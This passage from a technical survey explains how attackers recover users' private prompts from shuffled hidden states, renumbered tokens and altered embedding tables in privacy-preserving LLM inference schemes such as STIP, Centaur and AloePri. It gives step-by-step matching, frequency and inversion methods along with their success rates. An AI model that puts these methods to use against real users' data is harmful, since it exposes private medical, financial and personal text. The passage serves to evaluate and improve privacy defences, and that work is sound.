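Row C belongs to "knee", but testing "knee" on its own gives a state 0.5 away from it, because row C was also shaped by attention to the preceding "My". Once the attacker has recovered "My" and tests "My knee", the distance falls to 0.01, which is rounding noise.

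The attacker needed seven tests to rebuild the prompt, out of 64 possible three-token prompts in this toy vocabulary. A combined permutation of a table this size has 82,944 possible outcomes.

The attacker now also knows that the original order of the rows was B, C, A. They can line up the sorted entries of each row with those of the matching candidate to see how the scheme shuffled the entries, except for any that are nearly equal. Recovering the prompt therefore also reveals the shuffle, which was supposed to be impossible to guess.

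### What if the model has not yet applied attention?

Attention creates the position marks, so they do not exist before the first attention step. Before then, each row is a token's starting vector, unless the model has added position information. If the scheme has shuffled the rows, the attacker can identify every token by comparing the rows with the embedding table but cannot tell what order they were in. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same three rows.

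The attacker then knows the token multiset, meaning which tokens occur and how often. For a short prompt, that may be nearly as useful as the text itself. Fifty different tokens have about 10^64 possible orders. A language model could rank possible orders by how natural they sound, but the attacker could not use the rows to confirm which one was right.

Some older models, including GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's starting vector. An attacker could then recover the order before any attention step by testing combinations of token and position. Thomas and colleagues' attack on shuffled rows assumes at least one attention step, so the rows carry information about order even without position vectors. In PermLLM, one party sees shuffled values at every layer normalization, and many models apply the first normalization before any attention. Without position vectors, the values at that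 first normalization would reveal only which tokens appear and how many times, but the later values also carry information about order.

In Llama and Gemma, if a prompt opened with the same token twice and nothing came before it, both tokens would have the same hidden state at every layer, even after attention. These models use position only to calculate attention scores, and the second token would take a weighted average of two identical vectors, which gives the same vector whatever the scores are. This does not hurt the attack, because it makes no difference which of two identical rows the attacker removes first. Software for these models also normally puts a special start marker before the prompt, which makes the two states differ.

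### Trying likely tokens first

An attacker who tests tokens in arbitrary order has to test half the vocabulary on average before finding the correct one. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so each token of the prompt would take about 128,000 tests.

Thomas and colleagues shorten the search with a proposal model, a language model that ranks tokens by how likely they are to come next. After "My knee", it would rank "hurts" well above "parliament". They also used the model under attack as the proposal model, although any model with the same vocabulary could work.

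The ranking cut the average to about 100 tests per token, a 1,280-fold reduction for Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 8B has half as many tokens in its vocabulary, so the same average would be about a 640-fold reduction.

A few hard-to-predict tokens could account for the average of 100 tests per token, even though language models often rank the correct next token among their top few guesses. If 49 tokens took 20 tests each and one took 4,000, the average would be about 100. The attack should therefore be slower on unpredictable text, such as a random password. It can still recover such text because the ranking includes every token in the vocabulary.

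SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built for unshuffled hidden states, narrows the search by adjusting an artificial embedding and testing the real tokens near it, as Słowikowski and Majewski's method does. It took 28 seconds on average to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 Small, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tested tokens in random order. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it tested about 270 candidates for each prompt token, or about 0.21% of the vocabulary.

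The two methods seem to have opposite weaknesses. A proposal model reaches common words quickly and rare ones slowly. Słowikowski and Majewski found that their method failed most often on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which lie close together in the embedding table and are easy to confuse. The two researchers suggest that their method may recover random strings such as passwords more easily than ordinary prose.

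Thomas and colleagues' published algorithm accepts the first token whose distance is below the threshold, and goes through the whole vocabulary only if none qualifies. Nikolaou and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the attack must score every token in the vocabulary before choosing one.

### The price of stopping early

Stopping at the first match saves most of the search time, but the attacker may accept a plausible wrong token before testing the correct one. Thomas and colleagues traced most of their rare failures on unshuffled states to this. These failures usually involved unexpected formatting, such as a line break or a hyphen, or an accidental repetition like "the price price was high". The proposal model ranked a wrong token higher, and that token's distance was just below the threshold, so the attacker accepted it without testing the correct token, which typically had a smaller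 distance.

*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes a related attack on the keys and values that a model stores during inference. Values are the vectors that attention passes from one token to another, in proportions set by the queries and keys. The attack also runs candidate tokens through the model and accepts those whose results are close enough to the stored ones. With a cutoff based on three standard deviations, a wrong token passes about 0.13% of the time, and these errors can add up quickly.

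Even a cutoff that seems strict can lead the attacker to accept a wrong token before reaching the correct one. If the correct token is 64th in line, the attacker must reject 63 wrong ones first, and reaches the correct one only 91.84% of the time. If every token in a 50-token prompt were that far down the list, and the errors were independent, the attacker would recover the whole prompt only about 1.4% of the time. On a fine-tuned model, adjusting the cutoff for the expected rank of the correct token raised the success rate per token from 91.79% to 97.82%.

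Thomas and colleagues' thresholds have to be very strict. At 100 tests per token, a 50-token prompt takes about 5,000 tests. For a 99% chance that no wrong token is accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong token in each test can be only about two in a million. Tuning on 50 prompts can't measure such a small error rate precisely, and they say a larger tuning set might remove some of the remaining failures. An attacker with more time could also search the full vocabulary at every position instead of accepting the first token that passes.

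### Reusing work on the known tokens

Even with a good ranking, the basic loop repeats a lot of work. If the attacker has recovered 30 tokens and tests 100 candidates for the next one, the model processes the same 30 tokens 100 times.

The attacker doesn't need to reprocess the known tokens for each test. With causal attention, their keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so the attacker can compute them once and store them. Each test then requires only the calculations for the new token, which use the stored keys and values. Chat services use the same technique, called KV caching, to avoid reprocessing a conversation every time the model adds a token. They usually reuse the stored results as a single text grows, whereas the attacker reuses them to test many candidates for the next token.

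Thomas and colleagues measured the speedup from caching on ten prompts. It made the attack about 20 times faster on average, and between 15 and 30 times faster on each prompt. This is about what one would expect, because over a 50-token prompt, a test processes an average of 25.5 tokens without caching and only one with it.

With both shortcuts, recovering a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes instead of many hours. That is about 2.4 seconds per token, or about 40 tests per second. The attacker must recover the tokens in order, but can test many candidates for each position at once. Pal and colleagues say that prompts typically run from 20 to more than 4,000 tokens. At that rate, a 4,000-token prompt would take a little under three hours, though the time per token may rise because attention has more stored keys and values to process as the text grows.

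## How much of the prompt did the matching attack recover?

Thomas and colleagues tested the matching attack on 1,000 prompts for each model, layer and type of permutation. Even under the combined permutation, they recovered at least 97.6% of the prompts with every token correct.

The researchers attacked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have extra training in following requests. The prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used only pages gathered after both models' training data ended, because the proposal model might have memorized older text and ranked the correct tokens unrealistically high. To reduce computation, they cut each prompt to at most 50 tokens. They attacked hidden states from six layers. Gemma has 26 layers and Llama has 32.

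### Results for each shuffle

The table gives the percentage of prompts that they recovered perfectly.

| Layer | Gemma, no shuffle | Gemma, combined permutation | Llama, no shuffle | Llama, combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 97.8 |
| 11 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
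| 26 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.6 |

Thomas and colleagues report that the attack's success rate was essentially 100% under a token-order permutation. Under a hidden-dimension permutation, the rate was above 99% in the earlier layers and slightly lower in the later ones. Combining the two permutations reduced it slightly more than either did alone.

In these scores, a prompt counts as a failure even if 49 of its 50 tokens are correct. The attack did worst on Llama's layer 26, where it failed on 24 prompts. It therefore made a first mistake 24 times in up to 50,000 tokens, or roughly once in 2,000.

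The failed attempts still revealed a lot of text. If the attacker's first mistake is at the 40th token, the first 39 are still correct. Pal and colleagues report significant partial recovery in these cases. On Gemma, the average ROUGE-L score at the best layer rounded to a perfect 1.00 under every shuffle. Słowikowski and Majewski argue more generally that exact-match rates understate the privacy risk, because a nearly correct recovery can still expose a name, a medical term or a financial figure.

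### Why some prompts failed

Without a shuffle, the attack failed in only 4 of 12,000 attempts, and all 4 failures were on Llama's layers 21 and 26. Thomas and colleagues mainly blame early acceptance of a likely but wrong token, usually around unexpected formatting or an accidental repetition. Repetitions that are good English, as in "he had had an operation", caused no errors. This fits their explanation, since a proposal model can predict the second "had" but not the second "price" in "the price price was high". However, with so few failures, the diagnosis is based on only a handful of examples.

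Under the combined permutation, the attack failed in 143 of 12,000 attempts, 38 on Gemma and 105 on Llama. Thomas and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the stricter non-collision requirement, but the rates alone don't show the cause. A wrong token may have been closer than the correct one after sorting, in which case searching the full vocabulary would also fail. Alternatively, the correct token may have been the closest, but the attacker accepted another one first.

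A real attacker could probably do better by using several layers. STIP, PermLLM and Centaur all reveal shuffled values throughout the model, so the attacker could check each accepted token against the values from another layer. A wrong token would then have to pass both tests.

### Does the attack get harder in deeper layers?

On Gemma, success under the combined permutation fell slowly with depth, from 99.9% to 99.0%. Llama showed no clear trend, and its best result came from layer 11. With 1,000 prompts per test, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily be due to chance.

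The thresholds changed much more than the success rates. Between layers 1 and 21, Gemma's threshold for the combined permutation rose from 21 to 118, while the success rate fell by only 0.8 points. A higher threshold tolerates more noise, but it should also let in more wrong tokens unless the hidden states are further apart. Hidden states can move further apart with depth, as Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, so the attacker can use a higher threshold in later layers.

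The pattern changes near the end of each model. Gemma's thresholds for shuffled states fell by roughly half from layer 21 to layer 26, while Llama's roughly tripled from layer 26 to its last layer, 32. Thomas and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

The exact threshold does not seem to matter much. At Llama's layer 26, the best threshold Pal and colleagues found was 156 for unshuffled states but only 29.6 under a token-order permutation, even though the attacker measures distance the same way and faces the same rounding noise in both cases. Both thresholds gave nearly perfect results, and the researchers say good thresholds were quite easy to find.

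### How far do the results carry over?

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are small models from 2024, and some models have hundreds of billions of weights. Llama, the larger of the two, had the lower success rate under the combined permutation at every layer. However, the models also differ in their vocabularies, architecture and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size protects a prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski leave the same question open for their own attack, noting that a larger model's richer embeddings could separate similar tokens better or pack them into denser clusters.

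The attack takes more computation on a larger model, but an attacker who sees every layer can limit the increase by choosing an early one.

The prompts were also easy in some ways, because they were educational English prose, which a proposal model predicts well. Source code, tables and hastily typed messages contain more of the features that caused errors, such as line breaks, odd formatting and accidental repetitions. The attack might fail more often on such text, or take longer if the attacker uses stricter thresholds.

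Longer prompts give the attacker more chances to make a mistake. In small-scale tests on unshuffled states, Thomas and colleagues perfectly recovered nearly all prompts of more than 200 tokens. They do not report such tests for shuffled states. If the worst error rate on Llama stayed the same at every length, the attacker would perfectly recover about 91% of prompts with 200 tokens, but only about 14% of those with 4,000. The error rate could also rise, because a wrong token would have up to 4,000 shuffled rows to match instead of 50. But an attacker who went back to correct mistakes would do better.

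Finally, Thomas and colleagues shuffled the hidden states themselves and concluded from the results that the three schemes are insecure. This is a reasonable inference, but the schemes differ from the experiment in several ways:

- STIP and Centaur use the same shuffle for every row, while the experiment used a new one for each. This should make the schemes easier to attack. After recovering a few tokens, the attacker could work out most of the shared shuffle, undo it and continue as if the states were unshuffled.
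- Centaur calculates with secret shares made of whole numbers, which may round differently from the attacker's copy of the model. The attacker might need a higher threshold.
- PermLLM shows the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason why brute-force matching is not a concern in their scheme. The recovery rates matter for PermLLM only if someone else receives those values.

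STIP and Centaur also withhold the original weights from the server, so the attacker there needs extra steps before testing any tokens.

### Have other researchers confirmed the results?

The researchers who devised the attack work at or with Ritual, and they propose their own scheme, Cascade, to replace the ones they attacked. Independent tests are therefore particularly valuable.

Other groups have confirmed that testing one token at a time works on unshuffled states. Nikolaou and colleagues did so with SIPIT, as did Słowikowski and Majewski when they ran its published code. Their tests add GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B to the evidence, though neither model is newer or larger than Llama 3.1 8B. The tests don't involve sorting, so they can't confirm the success rates on shuffled states.

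*OSNIP* (2026), which proposes a different way of disguising prompts, includes a "vocabulary-matching attack" credited to Thomas and colleagues among its tests. But it describes the attack as projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary, which seems to differ from running every candidate through the model, so the results may be weak evidence about the original attack.

### Why did Centaur's own tests suggest it was safe?

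Luo and colleagues had attacked Centaur themselves before publishing it, and recovered almost nothing. They used three existing attacks:

- SIP trains an inversion model on other text, then uses it to predict the user's words from the observed values.
- EIA starts with a made-up input and adjusts it until the model produces values close to the observed ones. It searches over relaxed choices of tokens, meaning that it can blend several tokens while searching.
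- BRE works in a similar way but adjusts the embeddings directly.

Luo and colleagues attacked BERT-Large on sentences from a question-answering dataset and GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text. They targeted four sets of values from the first layer, where they thought leaks were most likely: the table of attention scores, the output of attention, the input to GeLU, and the output of the feed-forward network, which contains GeLU.

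The table shows each attack's average ROUGE-L score, out of 100, on the shuffled values, the same values unshuffled, and random numbers.

| Attack | BERT, no shuffle | BERT, shuffled | BERT, random numbers | GPT-2, no shuffle | GPT-2, shuffled | GPT-2, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 84.09 | 3.86 | 3.91 | 87.64 | 5.40 | 5.18 |
| EIA | 59.24 | 2.58 | 2.13 | 90.99 | 6.39 | 3.85 |
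| BRE | 38.45 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 75.47 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The attacks worked on unshuffled values. On GPT-2, EIA recovered most of the text from these values, but its score fell from 90.99 to 6.39 when Luo and colleagues shuffled them. They took the similarity between the shuffled and random scores as further confirmation that Centaur protects the prompt.

But the scores fell because these attacks depend on the order of the entries. EIA and BRE search for an input whose values match the observed ones. If they compare values position by position, even the true prompt looks like a bad match after a shuffle, just as "cat" looked worse than "dog" in the earlier example. SIP has a similar problem if its inversion model was trained on values in a different order.

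In separate tests, Luo and colleagues tried to recover the shuffle using methods that included the genetic algorithm described earlier. The matching attack needs neither the shuffle nor the original order of the entries.

Luo and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that shuffling stops three attacks designed for unshuffled values. It can't show that the shuffled values contain no more information about the prompt than random numbers do. That conclusion would require the scores to stay low against attackers who know the scheme and adapt to it. A simple adaptation would make EIA or BRE minimize the sorted distance instead of comparing entries in their given positions.

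On the output of attention in GPT-2, SIP scored 12.90 with shuffled values and 2.69 with random numbers. The difference could mean that the shuffled values leak a little of the prompt, but it could also be noise, because on GPT-2's attention scores SIP did better with random numbers (14.65) than with shuffled values (6.10).

The matching attack undermines Luo and colleagues' conclusion for causal models such as GPT-2, but not for BERT, whose two-way attention prevents an attacker from testing one token at a time. Their tests on BERT are still evidence that some standard attacks fail, though an attack adapted to the shuffle might succeed.

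## Can permuted token numbers be decoded by frequency or by matching embedding tables?

The matching attack requires running a model on thousands of candidate tokens. Some schemes may be open to simpler attacks because, like AloePri, they rely on a vocabulary permutation, which is a secret renumbering of tokens. The client normally keeps the same renumbering for every prompt, so a token always gets the same replacement. An attacker can try to undo the renumbering by counting how often each number appears, or by comparing the altered embedding table with the original.

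### A substitution cipher with 128,000 symbols

Suppose the renumbering turns "knee" into 60,431, and a patient writes "My knee hurts more than the other knee". The server receives eight renumbered tokens, and the second and last are both 60,431. The renumbering is a substitution cipher, which replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed secret table. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AloePri's renumbered text is such a cipher and keeps the original token frequencies.

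A classic substitution cipher replaces each letter with another symbol. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to rearrange 26 letters, but people still solve these ciphers as newspaper puzzles. They start by counting symbols, because the most common one in a long English message probably stands for E. One baseline decoder in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) works this way, giving each unknown symbol the most common English letter not yet used.

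The number of possible keys is therefore a poor measure of how hard a substitution cipher is to break. But this number is again the main argument for Equivariant Encryption, a scheme from the company Nesa. In *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) transform a model so that it works on secretly renumbered tokens. They describe smarter attacks than trying every renumbering. In one, the attacker starts with a guessed renumbering, swaps two tokens at a time and keeps each swap that makes the decoded text more plausible. Buban and colleagues expect such attacks to still require too much computation, but report no results from running them.

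*AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) adapts the idea to commercial services that accept only text. The client splits a prompt into tokens, renumbers them and turns the new numbers back into text, so that "Hello World" becomes "Dear crazy" followed by some punctuation. The client also pays the provider to fine-tune the model on examples translated the same way. Across four models, this method kept more than 81% of the original average score on seven benchmarks.

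To make the new language easier to learn, Kim and Kang replace each token with one that looks different but has a similar embedding. In one example, "16" becomes "116" and "ducks" becomes "Beetle". With a random renumbering, the models kept only 48% to 73% of their original scores.

### How frequency matching works

The attacker ranks the observed numbers from most to least frequent, does the same for the tokens in a public corpus, and pairs the two lists rank by rank. Suppose a server collects 10,000 renumbered tokens from patients' messages:

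| Rank | Observed number | Times seen | Public token at this rank | Actual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,244 | 803 | the | the |
| 2 | 97,310 | 412 | comma | comma |
| 3 | 4,466 | 281 | of | I |
| 400 | 60,431 | 2 | later | knee |
| 401 | 33,087 | 2 | white | hurts |

The first two guesses are correct. The third is wrong because "I" is more common in patients' writing than in the public corpus. At rank 400, the method is little better than chance. Hundreds of tokens appear exactly twice in a text of this length, so their order in the list is arbitrary.

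A rough calculation shows how far down the list counting can work. Assume that token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the token at rank r is 1/r times as common as the token at rank 1. In a vocabulary of 128,000, the token at rank r then makes up about 1/(12.3r) of the text. In n tokens of text, its expected count is n/(12.3r), which exceeds the next token's by about n/(12.3r²). Counts fluctuate by roughly their square root, so the gap is larger than the noise only if

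r³ < n/12.3.

To identify twice as many tokens, the attacker needs eight times as much text.

| Text observed | Ranks that counting can separate | Share of the text these tokens make up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 9 | 23% |
| 1 million tokens | 43 | 35% |
| 1 billion tokens | 433 | 54% |

This is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes the public corpus has exactly the same underlying frequencies as the private text. Even then, the attacker learns mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of". Separating all 128,000 ranks would take about 26 quadrillion tokens.

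Kim and Kang give the same explanation for why tokens are harder to decode than letters. The five most common letters make up over 40% of English text, and only 21 others remain. A token vocabulary also has a few very common tokens, but the remaining 100,000-plus differ only slightly in frequency.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Lin and colleagues tested frequency matching on Huatuo26M-Lite, a set of Chinese medical questions and answers. They varied how closely the attacker's public text resembled the private text. For each renumbered token, the attacker listed the 10 or 100 public tokens closest in frequency.

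They also tried a trained decipherment model, based on a 2021 method by Nada Aldarrab and Jonathan May. The model first replaces each symbol with its frequency rank within the message, so the input is the same for any secret renumbering. A transformer trained on pairs of enciphered and ordinary text then translates the ranks into words. The transformer can use the order and repetition of tokens, which frequency matching does not use. The last column gives the model's BLEU-4 score out of 100, which measures how many sequences of up to four words match the original.

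| Attacker's text | Correct token among 10 candidates | Correct token among 100 candidates | Decipherment model, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| Medical conversations | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same dataset | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

These percentages overstate what the attacker can read, because they count a token as recovered if it is anywhere on a list of 100 candidates. But 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include the right one less than 0.1% of the time, so the frequencies leak information. They leak much more to an attacker who has similar text, such as a hospital's published advice pages. The results should apply to any fixed renumbering, because AloePri's other protections do not change how often each number appears.

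Kim and Kang report that frequency matching recovered less than 0.01% of tokens. They matched only the most common tokens but calculated the percentage over every distinct token in their evaluation text. In a full vocabulary of 128,000, 0.01% is about a dozen tokens. Under Zipf's law, the dozen most common tokens make up a quarter of ordinary text, so a method with this score could still decode a fair number of the words on a page, though they would be the least informative ones.

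### What if the attacker knows some of the original text?

An attacker may also have pairs of original and renumbered text. For example, many services attach the same instructions to every prompt, and an attacker who knows those instructions can compare them with the renumbered version.

Kim and Kang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 up to 20 such pairs and asked it to translate new text. Its best BLEU score was 11.56, while basic comprehension typically requires 25 to 40. A translation model they trained on translated text and the English originals scored 11.40.

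However, asking a model to translate is an inefficient way to use the pairs. The cipher replaces tokens one for one, so an attacker who knows the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) can line up the two versions and read off most of the replacements. In Kim and Kang's test, 1,000 pairs revealed 19,673 tokens this way. They then tried to infer further tokens from the tokens that usually appear next to them, and report an accuracy below 0.22%.

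That figure seems to leave out the tokens that the pairs had already revealed. If those were the 19,673 most common tokens, they would make up about 85% of ordinary text under Zipf's law. The attacker might also learn more than one token from each replacement, because AlienLM mostly swaps tokens in pairs. If "ducks" becomes "Beetle", then "Beetle" usually becomes "ducks".

In another test, the attacker pooled pairs from several users who shared a renumbering, and kept only the replacements that the pairs consistently supported. This recovered 6.05% of tokens from 1,000 pairs, 4.77% from 5,000 and 2.15% from 10,000. An attacker with more pairs should do at least as well, since they could ignore the extra ones. The falling scores therefore suggest that recovery was limited by this attack, or by how Kim and Kang scored it, rather than by how much the pairs reveal.

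### Are these ciphers "easily broken"?

Thomas and colleagues are much less optimistic about such schemes. They write that substitution ciphers are "in general easily broken given sufficient data", and suggest that an attacker could use token frequencies and positions. They did not test this attack on tokens. The teams that ran tests were evaluating their own defenses, so they had less reason than an outside attacker to keep improving an attack that failed.

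Both views could be right, depending on how much data is "sufficient" and what the attacker does with it. Counting alone would take an impractical amount of text, as the calculation above shows, but context adds a lot of information. If an attacker has worked out "my left ... hurts", the missing token is probably a body part, and every other sentence containing the same number narrows it down further. An attacker could search for the renumbering that makes a large collection of messages most natural according to a language model, much like the swapping attack that Buban and colleagues describe. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Kim and Kang report such an attack. The decipherment model comes closest, and its score of 2.10 shows that using context does not guarantee success.

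The server may not have to wait for users to send renumbered text. In AloePri, it holds the altered model and can run it to generate as much renumbered text as it needs. If the original model is public, the server can also generate ordinary text from it. Apart from the renumbering, the two collections would then have nearly the same token frequencies, which removes the mismatch between public and private text.

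The tests therefore show that simple frequency matching reveals little of a prompt's content, but a determined attacker with millions of messages might still be able to decode a fixed renumbering. An attacker with the right tables of weights doesn't need to count token frequencies.

### Matching embedding tables

If a scheme only reorders the rows of the embedding table, the attacker can look for identical rows in the original table. If it also shuffles the entries within each row, the attacker first sorts the entries of each row in both tables.

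Take the embeddings for "My knee hurts" from the first section. The scheme moves the fourth entry of each row to the front and the second to the back, then reorders the rows. The server sees the second column of this table:

| Row in altered table | Entries | Sorted entries | Original row with the same sorted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, 4, 1, 0 | −3, 0, 1, 4 | hurts |
| 2 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 2, 3 | My |
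| 3 | 0, 1, −2, 5 | −2, 0, 1, 5 | knee |

In general, let W be the original table, Π the shuffle of its rows and π the shuffle of the entries. The server holds ΠWπ. Sorting each row cancels π, so

Sort(ΠWπ) = Π Sort(W).

The two sorted tables contain the same rows in a different order, so matching the rows reveals the whole renumbering. The attacker doesn't need any prompts or have to run the model. For a table of 128,000 rows with 4,096 entries each, the attacker sorts about 524 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

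This works as long as no two tokens have the same sorted row. Thomas and colleagues found that every row was still unique after sorting in the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models they checked. Unlike hidden states, these rows are copied from stored numbers rather than calculated, so there is no rounding noise to allow for.

Lin and colleagues call this a vocabulary-matching attack and credit it to Thomas and colleagues. The attacker never runs candidate tokens through the model, unlike in the matching attack from the previous sections.

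### When the server does not have the embedding table

STIP keeps the embedding table from the server. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways around this restriction, which would seem to rule out both table matching and the matching attack.

The first applies to models with tied embeddings, such as the Gemma family, where the model head is the transpose of the embedding table. A STIP server needs the head to calculate output scores, so it already holds a shuffled copy of the embedding table.

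Turn the server's head back on its side and call it H. Its rows are the tokens' embeddings in an unknown order, with their entries also shuffled. If Π is the shuffle of the rows and π₁ the shuffle of the entries, then H = ΠWπ₁. For each token in a prompt, the user sends wπ, where w is the token's row in W and π is the user's shuffle. The server then proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts wπ and every row of H. Exactly one row of H has the same sorted entries, so that row must be wπ₁.
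2. It compares wπ₁ with wπ to find the shuffle that turns the first into the second. This shuffle is π₁ᵀπ.
3. It applies the same shuffle to all of H, which gives ΠWπ₁π₁ᵀπ = ΠWπ.

The server now has the starting vector of every token, including tokens no user has sent, in the order the altered model requires. It can use these vectors as the candidates in the matching attack.

One token may not be enough for the second step. Weights usually have 16-bit precision, so a row of 4,096 entries is likely to contain some repeated values, and the server can't tell which copy moved to which position. Other tokens in the prompt will usually resolve this, because their repeated values are in different positions. In STIP itself, the server can probably skip this step, because the hidden states reach the head in the same order π that the user applies to the embeddings, so π₁ and π should be the same.

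If the head is a separate matrix, the server has to build its own list. Each time it receives a new starting vector, it sorts the vector and adds it to the list. Common tokens appear almost at once and rare ones much later. Thomas and colleagues say the only difference for the attacker is having to wait for enough requests.

STIP may not require even this much work. It shuffles every row the same way, so the server can directly identify which positions contain the same token, as it could with renumbered text. In Centaur, the cloud company already holds a shuffled embedding table, although Thomas and colleagues treat the table as hidden there too.

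### From vectors to words

After these steps, the server knows which vector belongs to each position in the prompt, but not which word it stands for. If the model is public, the server sorts the vector's entries and finds the match in the original table. If the model is private, the vectors are again symbols in a substitution cipher, the problem Thomas and colleagues had in mind when they called such ciphers easy to break.

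The near-perfect recovery rates are limited evidence that an attacker could read prompts sent to a private model in STIP, because the attacker in those experiments had the original embedding table and knew which token each row belonged to. Without those labels, the attacker would recover a sequence of unlabeled vectors and still have to decipher it.

An attacker can learn more from the vectors than from token numbers alone. Shuffling the entries of every row in the same way leaves the distances between rows unchanged, so tokens with similar meanings stay close together. Kim and Kang rely on earlier findings that different models arrange tokens in broadly similar ways, which lets them design a renumbering for one model using another model's embeddings. An attacker might use the same similarity to align a private table with a public one, though Thomas and colleagues do not discuss this.

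Exact table matching does not work against AlienLM, because the scheme keeps the model's embedding table in its original order and trains the model to give the tokens new meanings. Kim and Kang instead compared the fine-tuned vectors with the original ones and looked for each token's nearest neighbor, which was correct only 0.11% of the time. They found that the right token sometimes appeared among several plausible candidates, but argue that even three candidates per token would leave too many combinations to try. The same reasoning failed for shuffled hidden states. An attacker could use the surrounding words to choose among the three candidates for each token, without trying every combination.

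### Looking for what a transformation leaves unchanged

A designer could try to prevent table matching by multiplying the embedding table by a secret matrix, which changes the values themselves. However, the next layer has to undo that multiplication for the model to work. In AloePri, the altered embedding table is ΠWP, leaving aside the added noise, and one of the matrices that follows is QGZ. Here G is the original matrix, P and Q are secret matrices whose product is the identity, and Z is a shuffle. The server holds both altered matrices and can multiply them:

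(ΠWP)(QGZ) = ΠWGZ.

The secret matrices cancel, leaving only the shuffles. If the original model is public, the attacker can also calculate WG, so sorting the rows reveals the renumbering as before. Lin and colleagues list six combinations of weights that an attacker could use, and identify each token by a vote across the results from different layers.

Several of the same researchers published an earlier, similar attack in 2024, in *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*. It looks for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same when the scheme transforms the weights. For example, shuffling a row changes neither its sorted values nor its average.

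Some invariants survive multiplication by a secret matrix too. Imagine a table with one entry per token, containing 1, 2 and 4. The scheme multiplies everything by a secret factor of 5, which gives 5, 10 and 20. The attacker squares each entry and divides by the sum of all the squares. The first token gets 1/21 in the original table and 25/525 in the altered one, which is also 1/21. For a table Q with several entries per row, the same quantity for a row q is

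q(QᵀQ)⁻¹qᵀ.

If the scheme multiplies Q by any invertible matrix M, the row q becomes qM, and the quantity becomes qM(MᵀQᵀQM)⁻¹Mᵀqᵀ. The Ms cancel, leaving the original value. Reordering the rows doesn't change the value either, because QᵀQ is a sum over all of them. One number may not be enough to identify a token among 128,000, but Lin and colleagues calculate one for each of many small blocks of the attention weights.

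The sorted scores in the model's output are another invariant the attacker could use. Suppose the server runs the altered model on the single token 60,431, which stands for "knee". If the scheme reproduces the original model exactly, the next-token scores are the original model's scores for "knee" in a different order. The attacker could sort them and look for a match among the sorted scores that the public model gives for each one-token prompt. This should threaten any scheme that closely preserves a public model's scores and lets the server see them. Buban and colleagues report that their altered version of Llama 3.1 8B reproduces the original model's confidence in its first token with 99.999% fidelity, but they do not consider this attack.

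AloePri's noise obscures such invariants, but how well it does so depends heavily on the amount. When Lin and colleagues halved the recommended noise in the embedding table, sorting and matching recovered more than 30% of the tokens.

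## What can a trained inversion model recover?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to calculate the vector the server would receive for a known token. A designer can make this harder by changing the vectors in a way that depends on a secret, for instance by adding noise or blending the vectors of similar tokens. An inversion model is a neural network that learns from examples to predict the original tokens from the altered vectors, so it doesn't need an exact calculation.

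### The basic recipe

The attacker runs its own text through the model and the scheme, and records which tokens produced which vectors. Researchers call these records shadow data. The attacker trains a network on them, then gives the network the victim's vectors.

For each position in a prompt, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

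−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct token at position i. Suppose the network gives "My" a probability of 0.5, "knee" 0.1 and "hurts" 0.8. The loss is 1.07, mostly because of "knee". If further training raises the probability of "knee" to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.48.

A trained inversion model also works on language models with two-way attention, because it takes the hidden states directly as input and doesn't have to rebuild the prompt from left to right.

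A secret permutation makes inversion harder because the attacker has to simulate the scheme with a permutation of its own. Take the earlier hidden state for "cat", (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1). If the attacker's permutation puts the third entry first, the network may learn that a vector starting with 0.9 means "cat". But if the victim's permutation puts the second entry first, the vector for "cat" starts with −0.5. The network can have a very low loss on the shadow data and still fail on the victim's vectors, because it partly learned the attacker's permutation.

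The victim's secret permutation doesn't make an inversion model harder to train if the attacker can get examples shuffled with it. A fixed permutation moves each entry of a hidden state to the same place every time, so a network can learn from the shuffled vectors as easily as from unshuffled ones.

### Early inversion models

In 2021, Kai Kugler and colleagues published InvBert, which reconstructs text from BERT's hidden states. It uses only the supervised training described above, and later researchers adopted it as a standard attack for testing new schemes.

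In *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked larger models in a setting where the user runs the early layers and a provider runs the rest. They began with two methods that require no training. One passes a hidden state straight to the model head and picks the most likely token, and the other picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the hidden state. Neither worked well near the end of the model. At layer 30 of Llama 2 7B, the better method's F1 score, which measures how many words the recovered and original texts share, was 26 out of 100.

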